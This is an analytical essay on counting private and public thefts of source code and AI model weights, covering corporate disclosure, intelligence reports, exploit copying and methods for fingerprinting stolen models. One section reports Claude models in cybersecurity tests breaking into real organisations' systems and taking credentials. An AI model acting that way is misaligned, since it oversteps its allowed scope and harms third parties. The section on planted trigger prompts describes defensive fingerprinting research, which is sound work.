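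Of the four cases, only those of Symantec and F5 belong in a count of code or weight thefts, because both companies lost source code. Another case involved chip designs, which are a different kind of secret, and the OpenAI hacker took neither code nor weights.

Only F5 revealed the main facts itself, and it was also the quickest. That is consistent with the SEC's rule having an effect, but one case can't show it, particularly since F5 also had security updates to distribute. The table can't be used to work out a typical delay either, because it includes only delays that have ended. Any company that noticed an intrusion in 2020 and still hasn't disclosed it is missing. Statisticians can sometimes correct for unfinished delays, but only if they already know the usual pattern of reporting.

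### What Anthropic found when it looked

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic began searching records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Within about a day, Anthropic identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

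In these cases, models reached external systems during tests. They were not thefts of Anthropic's source code or weights, and Anthropic found no sign that a model had copied itself out. But they show how many incidents a company can miss in records it already has.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left the tests connected to the internet when they should not have been. In one test, a model could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. This happened in four separate runs, so the three incidents came from six runs in total, about one in every 23,500 runs.

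Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this at the time, and neither did the two victims Anthropic had reached when it published its account. In early July, a researcher who asked everyone involved would have counted zero incidents.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and in August found a fourth incident, which dated from January. This search covered about 3,400 times as many records as the first and added one incident to the three already found. That suggests the first search had looked in the right place and that few incidents of this kind remained in the records. Other kinds could still have been there, since a search finds only what its designers chose to look for.

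A plot of these incidents by disclosure date would show none in the first half of 2026 and then a sudden cluster in the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one of these disclosures, in which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests. The cases from Anthropic's search, however, occurred as far back as January. Models may also have become more likely to cause such incidents, but the timing of the reports can't show this, because one disclosure prompted Anthropic's search.

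News coverage also made the incidents harder to classify. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* was later corrected to make clear that the models had not "escaped" their test environment, which someone had left connected. A compiler who saved the first version might have listed the incidents as escapes, alongside OpenAI's.

Developers could search for overlooked thefts in the same way, by looking through old network logs for large transfers or checking the accounts of employees who left for a competitor. Google found Linwei Ding's earlier uploads like this, after a tip led it to investigate him. But such a search would probably find a smaller share of incidents than a search of test transcripts does. A test transcript records each step a model takes, and the model in these cases was not trying to hide. Network logs are less complete, companies delete them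 after a while, and a skilled intruder may erase or avoid them.

No law made Anthropic carry out its search. The reporting duties in California and New York begin when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to suspect one, so a company that never looks has nothing to report. A strict reporting duty could discourage a company from looking, because each discovery brings paperwork and possible embarrassment. The EU's code goes a little further by committing developers to track serious incidents and check sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases. Those sources would help a developer learn of a public leak but are unlikely to mention a secret theft.

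### Reasons for silence

Companies stay silent about breaches partly for financial reasons. F5's shares fell 5% on the day it disclosed the cyberattack, according to *F5 stock falls after disclosure of nation-state cyberattack* (2025). In its filing, F5 also listed lawsuits, regulatory inquiries and damage to its relationships with customers and employees among the possible consequences. Shareholders may well benefit from knowing about a theft, but the managers who decide whether to announce it must deal with the immediate reaction.

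Uncertainty also discourages disclosure. A company in Symantec's position in 2006 might never get proof of a theft, and announcing one without proof would bring all the bad publicity for something that might not have happened.

Other reasons concern security and are harder to dismiss. Intruders who learn from an announcement that they have been found may destroy evidence or hide elsewhere in the network. Publishing details of a theft like F5's before updates are ready could also help other attackers find the same flaws. The Justice Department evidently saw some risk of this sort, since it supported a delay.

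In May 2025 five US banking and financial associations petitioned the SEC to withdraw Item 1.05. According to LexBlog, they argued that public disclosure directly conflicts with the confidential reports that other rules require. The associations have an obvious interest in disclosing less, but the requirements do conflict, because an agency may want to investigate quietly while the SEC's deadline is running. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), which trade groups sent to the SEC that April, cited the petition again. If the SEC withdrew the item, companies might report thefts like F5's to the government but never disclose them publicly.

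Confidential reporting could still produce better figures than public disclosure. A company that does not have to fear publicity may report a theft sooner, and may report one it only suspects. To make reporting easier, the European Commission published a standard form for serious incidents in November 2025, described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

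A reporting duty would help researchers only if it covered thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, as New York's original law did, and if the agency published totals, as New York's amended law requires. Legislators have so far not combined the two. A yearly count of confirmed thefts of model weights, split by whether the files had become public, would set a minimum for private thefts and so lower the maximum possible share of thefts that become public.

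Companies might not comply with a duty to report, as some contractors have failed to report intrusions to the US military despite having one. Keeping the company anonymous would also be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If an agency announced that one of them had lost its weights, journalists would start asking all of them the same day, and each denial would narrow the list. An agency could avoid this by combining several years or several kinds of incident, but the figure would be less useful for estimating how many thefts stay private.

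## Intelligence and security-firm reports

A company can disclose only the thefts it knows about. Government agencies and security firms sometimes learn of a theft before the victim does, because they track the thieves rather than any one company. This makes them the most likely source of information about quiet thefts by foreign states. But they publish only part of what they know, and they choose that part for their own reasons.

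### Learning of a theft before the victim

Hackers who work for a government usually move stolen files through rented or hijacked servers, and use similar servers to control the programs they have planted in victims' networks. An intelligence agency that gets access to such a server may find files from many companies on it. The agency may also intercept the hackers' communications or recruit someone who works with them.

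One victim can also lead investigators to others. After a break-in, they note the addresses of the intruder's servers and the distinctive features of the malware, then look for the same traces elsewhere. A security firm can search all its customers' networks for them.

Brookings' *What Federal Cyber Breach Notifications Really Mean for Business*, a March 2014 op-ed, describes how federal agents told many American companies that they had been breached. An agent would visit the company's security team, show credentials and present copies of the company's stolen data, along with a few clues such as server addresses and the dates when the intruders were active. The government had collected these while watching foreign groups break into thousands of victims a year. An agent with the stolen files can show a company at once what it lost, whereas Symantec took six years to work out what it had lost.

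None of this works for hackers whom nobody is tracking. An agency with access to one group's servers might see almost all of that group's thefts and none of another's. A security firm sees only the intruders who target its customers and leave traces it can recognise. The chance of detection can therefore differ greatly between two groups that work for the same government. Agencies also know about different intrusions, as a Senate inquiry found when it compared their lists.

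Hackers can also become harder to track. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) summarises an April 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners about a "major shift" among Chinese hackers. Most Chinese hacking groups now seem to work through large networks of hijacked home routers and similar devices. Several groups may share one network, and its operators keep replacing the devices. An IP address that once led investigators to one group's server may now lead to a family's router, with no clear sign of who was using it.

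### The NSA map and the 3,000 notifications

Two official counts from this period reached the public, one through a leak and the other through a White House official.

In July 2015 NBC News published a secret map that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had prepared in February 2014. The map covered about five years and, according to Matthews (2015) in *This map shows China’s cyber invasion of the U.S. is well underway*, marked more than 600 successful Chinese attempts to steal corporate secrets, military secrets and data about critical infrastructure. Intelligence sources said the hackers had taken specifications for hybrid cars, formulas for drugs and details of air traffic control systems. The Daily Dot reported that people who worked in intelligence had verified the map.

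The other count came from Lisa Monaco, a White House adviser. She told industry executives in 2014 that federal agents had notified more than 3,000 US companies in 2013 that they had been hacked. The FBI made about 2,000 of these notifications, in person or by phone. According to Brookings, security specialists had known about the visits for years, but not how many there were.

Far less was public at the time. Google had announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant reported that one Chinese military unit had stolen data from at least 141 organisations, but named almost none of them. The US indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 named six victims. Even if all six were on the NSA's map, they would make up only about 1% of it.

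| | NSA map | Notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More than 600 | More than 3,000 |
| Period | About five years, to early 2014 | 2013 |
| Hackers | Chinese | Foreign governments and serious criminals |
| Victims | US companies and government bodies | US companies |
| Separate figure for source code | None | None |

The two totals can't be added or compared directly. The notifications include companies robbed by criminals, and some companies that Chinese hackers robbed in 2013 may appear in both counts.

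It isn't clear what a dot on the map represents. Matthews describes each as an individual attack, The Hill's *Secret NSA map reveals China’s successful hacks* counts companies and government agencies, and The Daily Dot counts locations. A company that lost data in three separate break-ins at two offices could be three dots by the first description, one by the second and two by the third. The notifications count companies, which is clearer but hides repeated thefts from the same company. Brookings calls 3,000 a lower bound on the number of intrusions for that reason, and says Mandiant's consultants had found as many as seven separate groups in one company's network.

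Neither count separates theft of source code from theft of emails, designs or bank card numbers, so neither gives a minimum number of code thefts. Even if only one in a hundred of the notified companies had lost source code, that would be 30 thefts in one year. Adding 30 private thefts to the invented example of 12 public releases and 8 known private thefts would lower the maximum public share from 60% to 24%. The one-in-a-hundred rate is also invented, and nobody outside the government can check it.

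Both counts mostly cover thefts that somebody knew about but did not disclose. The company also knew once an agent had visited. Both omit thefts by groups the agencies weren't following.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Google-owned Mandiant publishes yearly figures on the intrusions it investigates. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time, the time an intruder is present before being detected, of 14 days for cases from 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Spies have good reason to stay hidden, whereas a criminal who locks a company's files has to contact the company to demand a ransom.

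Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the cases. Outsiders such as the FBI or a security firm notified them in 34%, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers notified the victim 44% of the time.

Victims seem to have become better at finding intruders. In 2014 Brookings cited Mandiant figures showing that victims learned of about two-thirds of intrusions from outsiders, and a Verizon survey that put the share at 70%. But some of the change could come from a different mix of cases, since many victims now learn of an intrusion from extortionists when they might once have learned of it from an investigator.

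These percentages cover only intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant investigated. Suppose intruders broke into 100 companies, of which 26 noticed, 17 heard from outsiders, 7 from the attackers and 50 never found out. If Mandiant investigated all 50 known cases, it would report the same percentages, but only 26% of the victims would have found the intruder themselves.

The median dwell time has the same problem. An intrusion that nobody ever discovers has no dwell time, so the calculation leaves it out, although it would belong at the long end. Suppose investigators found 60 of 100 espionage intrusions, with a median dwell time of 122 days, and nobody ever found the other 40. The median for all 100 would be the time by which investigators had found 50 of them, which is well above 122 days. If they had found fewer than half, there would be no median, because most of the intrusions would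 never be discovered.

Better detection can lengthen the median. If investigators learn to recognise an old, well-hidden group, they will add many long intrusions to that year's figures. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Koreans working covertly in companies' IT departments. The figures don't show whether such cases became more common or investigators found more of them.

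Hackers can stay in a network for more than a year before they are discovered. Google reported in September 2025 that suspected Chinese hackers had stayed in American organisations' networks for an average of 393 days using BRICKSTORM, a program that lets hackers return to a network they have already entered (Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*). They put it on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so a company that discovered a 393-day intrusion would have lost the records of about the first ten months, including those showing how the hackers got in and perhaps what they took.

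Some of the hackers' targets were technology companies. John Hultquist, a Google analyst, told CyberScoop that the group could study stolen source code to find ways into a product and obtain "a skeleton key to that technology". The hackers would then have a strong reason not to publish the code, because doing so would prompt the maker to look for the same flaws and fix them. The thefts that could most harm a software company's customers may therefore be among the least likely to become public.

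Investigators found many more intrusions once they knew what to look for. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports that, a few months after Google's warning, officials described dozens of affected organisations and intrusions that went back at least three years. Google expected companies to keep finding traces for at least two more years, so today's count of intrusions from 2024 or 2025 is probably too low.

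### The distillation advisory of September 2026

Public accusations about AI have mostly concerned distillation. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

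The advisory alleged that Moonshot queried 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. StepFun spread requests over pools of employees' accounts, and other requests went through resellers that hid who sent them.

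American companies can measure much of this because every request passes through their servers. Uren notes that Anthropic had already reported 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February, and that Google had reported one campaign of 100,000 queries. But the agencies warned that the Chinese companies split their requests among several providers, so no single provider could see them all.

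It is harder to measure how much the answers improved the models trained on them. SecureWorld lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among DeepSeek's targets, and R1 and V3 among the models that DeepSeek trained on the results. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before either American model came out. The agencies presumably meant later versions of V3 and R1, but a list of targets doesn't show how much each one contributed. The agencies also called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, but nobody could tell that from the request logs, because it is a judgement about the companies' research as a whole.

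The agencies made a still weaker claim about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed or coordinated them. A researcher who listed the six campaigns as state operations would go beyond what the agencies alleged.

China denied the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the country's AI progress came from self-reliance and that she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry said the allegations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use on Chinese models, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US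 cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

Neither ministry answered the claims about individual companies. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) noted that the companies apparently hadn't either. The denial is therefore unpersuasive about the volume of requests, though the ministry was right that distillation is common.

Nobody in this exchange alleged that the six companies had stolen model weights. News coverage can obscure the difference between stealing weights and what was alleged. In April, after the White House made similar accusations in a memo, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreigners "cracking into" American networks to extract models. But the passage of the memo that Uren quotes is about proxy accounts and tricks for getting a model to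 reveal proprietary information.

### Whether heavy querying means a firm lacks the weights

The advisory might still be indirect evidence that these firms did not have Claude's weights. A firm that had them could run Claude on its own computers and would not need thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic could not detect the firm's requests, limit them or secretly give it worse answers, which are the measures the agencies now recommend. The firm could also see the reasoning that American providers try to hide, which DeepSeek allegedly tried to obtain by asking models to explain themselves step by step.

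The White House's account fits this reading. According to the Washington Examiner, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the distillers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models and instead made similar ones to sell for less. A firm with the weights would already have those capabilities.

But the inference applies only to the models a firm was querying at the time. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that MiniMax lacked that model's weights at release, but not that it lacked an older model's weights. Even a firm that had stolen one company's best model would have a reason to query other companies' models, since they have different strengths.

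A firm short of chips might also query an American company's model even if it already had the weights. Running a frontier model millions of times takes a lot of computing power, which Chinese developers struggle to get because of US export controls. Queries to the American company run on that company's chips, and resellers offered access at a fraction of the official price. The firm might also worry that storing and running a stolen model would expose the theft.

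As an invented example, suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that a firm holds a particular model's weights. If a firm without the weights would query the model heavily 90% of the time, and a firm with them only 30% of the time, evidence of heavy querying lowers the chance to about 4%. If a shortage of chips means that a firm with the weights would still query the model heavily 80% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. The argument therefore depends a lot on how useful the weights would be to a firm short of chips.

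It is much weaker for an intelligence service, which may hold weights that the firms have never seen. Giving them to a firm would let more people know about the theft, and the firm's engineers might talk or release a product that revealed it. A service might want a model mainly to find software flaws or analyse intercepted messages, and could do that without giving DeepSeek the weights for a commercial chatbot.

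On the other hand, the Chinese government wants its AI companies to catch up, so an intelligence service that had the weights would be under some pressure to share them. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance that a service has a leading American model, and assumes that any firm that received it would stop querying. If the service would share the model half the time, learning that all six firms are still querying lowers the chance to 11%. If it would share only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 18%. Heavy querying is therefore decent evidence about what a firm has in its own data centre but poor evidence about what an intelligence service has.

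### What thieves could do and what officials have reported

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, examines how someone might steal a frontier model's weights. It lists 38 methods, from exploiting unknown software flaws to recruiting employees, and estimates how likely five kinds of attacker would be to succeed with each. The weakest attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the strongest is a state operation with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

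These are expert judgements about what would happen if someone tried. Like the Discord group's access to Mythos, they don't show whether any state has tried. The RAND analysis is a good reason not to be reassured by the empty public record, since the attackers most likely to succeed are also the most likely to avoid notice. But it can't be used to fill in the missing cases.

In February 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" actors, the industry's term for hacking groups believed to work for a government. The extraction attempts it had seen came from private companies. Google knows most about attacks on its own products, and it can report only what it notices. Its statement also came before Mythos and other models that are much better at hacking had given governments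 a stronger reason to attempt such attacks.

Congress has also looked at the question, but its public findings concern other kinds of loss. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2025 about the theft of AI secrets, including weights, one congressman cited DeepSeek, which American officials suspected of copying models by querying them (The Washington Times (2025)). The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) put chip smuggling and distillation in its headline.

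In the newest of these investigations, published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the same select committee, concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities "extracted from American models". It also reported that a new model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Stolen weights could explain such quick progress, but so could Zhipu's own research and distillation.

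The committees received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex. A theft of weights described only in the annex would belong to Haverkamp's "twilight figure", but nothing public suggests that the annex includes one. As of early December 2026, no US agency or leading developer appears to have said publicly that a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights.

### The interests of those who report

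Everyone who publishes this information has something to gain from it. The NSA argued in its announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to launch cyberattacks. The advisory also supported a wider White House policy on distillation and appeared a few weeks before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The Next Web pointed out that cheap Chinese models had been taking business from American ones, and that attributing their low prices to theft helps the American companies. China's commerce ministry made much the same complaint about American motives, but it was also protecting its own companies.

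These motives give more reason to doubt some claims than others. The agencies would have taken a considerable risk by inventing a list of which company queried which model, because American developers have the logs. A political purpose could most easily have affected the wording of their claims that distillation was the core of Chinese companies' strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

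The NSA prepared its map for internal use, so the agency had less reason to shape it for the public. But agencies also use internal briefings to argue for money and authority, and whoever gave NBC the map chose what to leak.

Security firms sell protection against the threats they describe. Days after NBC published the map, Sjouwerman (2015) called it "great ammo to get more IT security budget" in *Leaked NSA slides*, a post on the blog of the security-training company KnowBe4. Kutscher (2026) announced Mandiant's figures in *M-Trends 2026*, together with recommendations that include Google's own security framework and an account of how Mandiant's teams test companies' defences. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and Mandiant also reported that victims were finding more intrusions themselves, which is not an alarming result. But a firm has little commercial reason to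 study the groups it cannot detect or to publicise the intrusions it missed.

Agencies and companies also have reasons to keep quiet. An agency that announced a theft of model weights might reveal that it had access to the thief's servers, and the thief would then move elsewhere. The agency might also have to explain why it hadn't warned the developer in time.

AI developers have much less to lose by reporting distillation than by reporting stolen weights. They can blame distillation on customers who broke their terms, and the accusation supports the stronger chip export controls that leading developers have asked for, whereas reporting a theft means admitting that their security failed. We would therefore expect many public reports of distillation and very few of stolen weights, even if several developers had lost theirs.

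## Recognising stolen code or a stolen model in use

Even if nobody reports a theft, someone may recognise the stolen material when the thief uses it, as AMSC's engineers did with the software from Sinovel's turbine. Anyone trying to do this needs a sample of what the thief is using and something to compare it with. Researchers eventually had both for two American hacking tools. The developer of a stolen AI model still has the original for comparison, but may never get a sample.

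### An American exploit in Chinese hands

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a team that researchers believe belongs to the NSA. The Shadow Brokers' best-known release, on 14 April 2017, included EternalBlue, which other hackers used a month later in the WannaCry ransomware outbreak.

Almost four years later, *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a report for the security company Check Point, showed that the Chinese hacking group APT31 had copied one of these tools long before the release. The tool, codenamed EpMe, is an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It gives full control of a Windows computer to a hacker who already has some access to it. APT31 built its own version, Jian, in 2014 and was using it by 2015.

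The researchers came across stolen American tools while studying how Chinese groups write exploits. One exploit they examined, which Lockheed Martin's security team had caught and reported to Microsoft, contained an unusual table of settings for different versions of Windows. They searched for other programs with the same table and found two, both from the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release.

One of the two, EpMe, exploited the same flaw as Jian. That alone proved little, because two groups can find a flaw independently, which researchers call a "bug collision". Better evidence came from details that did not affect whether the exploit worked. Both programs named a window "h", used the same arbitrary coordinates and print job number, and contained the same meaningless two-character string. They also laid out a set of fake objects in memory in the same way.

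These details show that one group copied the other, but not which one did the copying. Jian included code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group had a reason to write that code, because EpMe shared a module with a sister exploit, EpMo, that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 had no known use for it and probably copied it without realising that it did nothing. APT31's programmers had left a message in Jian that wrongly described the flaw as an "overflow". Equation Group exploits had used the window name "h" since 2008.

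The date stamp in the core of Jian is from October 2014, and EpMe dates from 2013. Even if these dates are fake, APT31 can't have got the tool from the April 2017 release, because Lockheed Martin had already reported the flaw and Microsoft had fixed it in March.

### Theft or capture

In 2019 Symantec's *Buckeye* reported that a second group, known as Buckeye or APT3, had used a version of DoublePulsar on 31 March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. DoublePulsar is a backdoor, a program that lets hackers keep getting into a computer. The group used it against a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, against an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec does not name countries in such reports, but CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the EU's institutions, described the group as Chinese. Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News he was surprised that the hackers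 had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing.

Nobody outside the groups seems to know how they got the tools. Itkin and Cohen suggest that APT31 may have captured EpMe when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target or a third party's network that APT31 was also watching. APT31 may also have broken into the Equation Group's own systems. The researchers are confident that APT31 had the actual files, because Jian drew on both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of EpMe. But this doesn't show a break-in, because an attacker often has to put an exploit on the target's computer to use it, and a careful target can keep a copy.

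Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely watched an Equation Group attack and rebuilt the tool from the network traffic. It found less support for theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by an insider. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the program that the Equation Group used to manage such tools, which suggests that Buckeye had seen only a few of them. But its version of DoublePulsar worked on newer versions of Windows than the published one and had an extra layer of disguise that the original developers may have written. This makes it hard to be sure that Buckeye saw only network traffic.

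A group that captures a tool someone used against it has not stolen the tool in the usual sense, and this affects the count. In the invented example of 12 public and 8 private thefts, adding both cases as thefts would lower the known public share from 60% to 55%, while treating them as captures would leave it at 60%. A careful compiler would list them as private use of uncertain origin, although the word "stole" appeared in headlines about APT31.

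### What the leak made it possible to find

EpMe belongs on both sides of the ratio, because APT31 used it privately and the Shadow Brokers later made it public. The two groups probably acquired it separately, so a list of thefts should have an entry for each, if APT31's acquisition was a theft at all. A list of stolen items would have only one entry for EpMe, and marking that entry "public" because anyone can now download it would leave the years of private use out of the count.

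Microsoft publicly described Jian as a Chinese exploit on 27 March 2017. The NSA may have recognised its own work in that description, but outsiders had nothing to compare it with until the Shadow Brokers published the original 18 days later.

Even then, the match took years. EpMo had been on GitHub for four years, but Itkin and Cohen believe nobody had publicly mentioned it before they did. A leak is easy to count once the stolen files are published, but people still have to read the files to find earlier thefts.

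Private use that researchers discover in this way is not a representative sample of all private use. Suppose Chinese groups had also copied ten American tools that the Shadow Brokers never published. Check Point's search would have found none of them, and outsiders would probably have credited them to Chinese programmers. So we can't use these two cases to estimate how often a state steals a tool that nobody leaks.

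### Comparing weights

A copied AI model can also contain details that an independent developer would have no reason to reproduce. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they learned from the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Someone who has both files can calculate how similar the weights at matching positions are. The result is close to 1 for a copy and close to 0 for an unrelated model.

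*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that identifies a model's parent by reading only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. In one check, a compressed copy of the model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool also uses several other measurements, such as how widely the weights vary in each layer. In a test on models with documented origins, it picked the right parent for all 13 and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

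A method that raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%, by the rule of three. The rate might be higher because the same models appeared in many of the comparisons. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models in July 2026. If a developer compared all of them with its stolen model, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 2,900 wrong matches. A match found by searching every model therefore needs more confirmation than a match with a model already under suspicion.

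Merging, which means combining the weights of several models, does not necessarily hide the parent models. Two of the most common methods take something close to a weighted average, so software can work out the proportions. For a merge whose creator had published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, but they had to tell the software which parents to consider.

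Larger changes can make the comparison fail. The tool found no match for SOLAR, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes a method that can compare models with different numbers of layers. A thief can also reorder or rotate the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged but break a direct comparison. Some measurements are designed to withstand this, but Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that their tool can catch someone determined to evade it.

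A comparison of weights will not detect distillation. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) treats a distilled model as independent of its teacher because the two started from different random numbers. This helps in counting thefts because a close match is evidence that someone copied the weights, not just the model's abilities.

### The dispute over Pangu

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Huawei may have done so by "upcycling", or expanding an existing model into a larger one and training it further.

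The group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer and plotted the result from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927. Bin Adil and Aamir put the usual figure for unrelated models at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the allegation. Its Noah's Ark Lab said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had followed the licences of any open-source code it used. HonestAGI's online repository was later taken offline, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis during the dispute.

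A correlation of 0.927 is a good reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence than a near-exact match between individual weights, because each curve reduces billions of numbers to a few dozen points. Unrelated models can reach 0.7 because their layers tend to follow similar trends. Knowing how often two unrelated models reach 0.9 by chance would require comparing a large set of them.

Even if the allegation is true, the case doesn't belong in a count of stolen weights, because Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B for anyone to download and modify. Huawei would have misled people about where its model came from and might have broken the licence, but it would not have needed to steal anything. The best-known disputes of this kind involve published models because outsiders can examine both models.

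### Comparing answers

A thief can offer a stolen model through a chat service without revealing the weights. The developer can still ask the model questions and compare its answers with the original's. Questions that the original gets wrong in an unusual way are the most revealing. Most questions are useless for this, since any good model answers them correctly.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for such questions systematically. For each original model, they start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep those where the model consistently prefers the same wrong answer, even when the options are reordered. They discard questions where an unrelated model often makes the same mistake, then select the best 40. They ask the suspect model each one with the options in four different orders, which gives 160 answers to compare.

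In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original on 39 of 40 selected questions, while a separately trained Qwen model matched it on only 10. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21, a much less convincing difference.

The researchers then tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related through fine-tuning, merging, compression or other changes. With the threshold set to wrongly flag at most 1% of unrelated pairs, the method detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). That is impressive for 40 questions, but false alarms would still be a problem in a broad search. If 5 of 1,000 online services used a stolen model, the test would probably find 4 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others.

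The test set included models that its creators call distilled, but these started from the original model's weights and were then trained on another model's answers. The results therefore don't show whether the method would flag a separately built model trained on the original's answers. If it did, the original's developer might mistake distillation for theft.

Published detection rates are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that four older methods detected only 7% to 19% of the related pairs. One of the four, LLMPrint, had done far better in the paper that introduced it, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025). There it recognised 88% to 94% of models that had been trained further, with no false alarms, and 64 of 70 merged models. Zhang and colleagues used a version of LLMPrint with fewer prompts, and they often formatted questions differently for the original and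 suspect models. When they used the same format for both, the best older method reached 82%, much closer to their own method's 90%.

None of the suspects in the *Stemma* tests were trying to avoid detection. A thief who knew that the questions came from a public collection could train the model to answer that kind of question differently. Developers could respond by using private questions.

### Planted triggers

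A developer can also prepare for a theft by training a model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. After a theft, the developer enters the prompt into a suspicious service and checks for that answer. The answer must be one that other models seldom give, but the prompt should look ordinary, or the thief can filter it out.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, use ordinary unfinished sentences as prompts. For each prompt, they rank the words the model might produce next and exclude the most likely ones, which together account for at least 80% of the probability. They then choose at random from the next few words, which are sensible but uncommon, and train the model to produce the chosen word. They planted 24,576 of these prompt-and-word pairs in a model with 8 billion parameters without greatly reducing its performance.

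Developers need many triggers because each one may work only once. The thief sees every prompt and, after a public accusation, can block the triggers the developer used.

Many triggers also make coincidence easier to rule out. If the developer tries M triggers, and chose each secret answer from k equally likely words, the chance that an unrelated model gives at least m of the answers is no more than

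e^(−2(m − M/k)² / M)

for any m above M/k, the most matches to expect by luck. With 100 triggers and k = 3, an unrelated model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 60 right. A developer could therefore make a strong case even if 40 of the triggers had stopped working. With only 10 triggers, 8 matches could still happen by luck up to 1.3% of the time.

Changes to the model can erase some of the triggers. In *Construction-Driven Injection*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of trigger, which mixes words from several less common languages. The table shows how many triggers still worked in each study.

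| Change to the model | Nasery and colleagues (8 billion parameters) | Cui and colleagues (9 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 77% | 88–94% |
| Merging in equal parts with another model | 61% | – |
| Merging, with the marked model contributing a fifth | about 10% | – |
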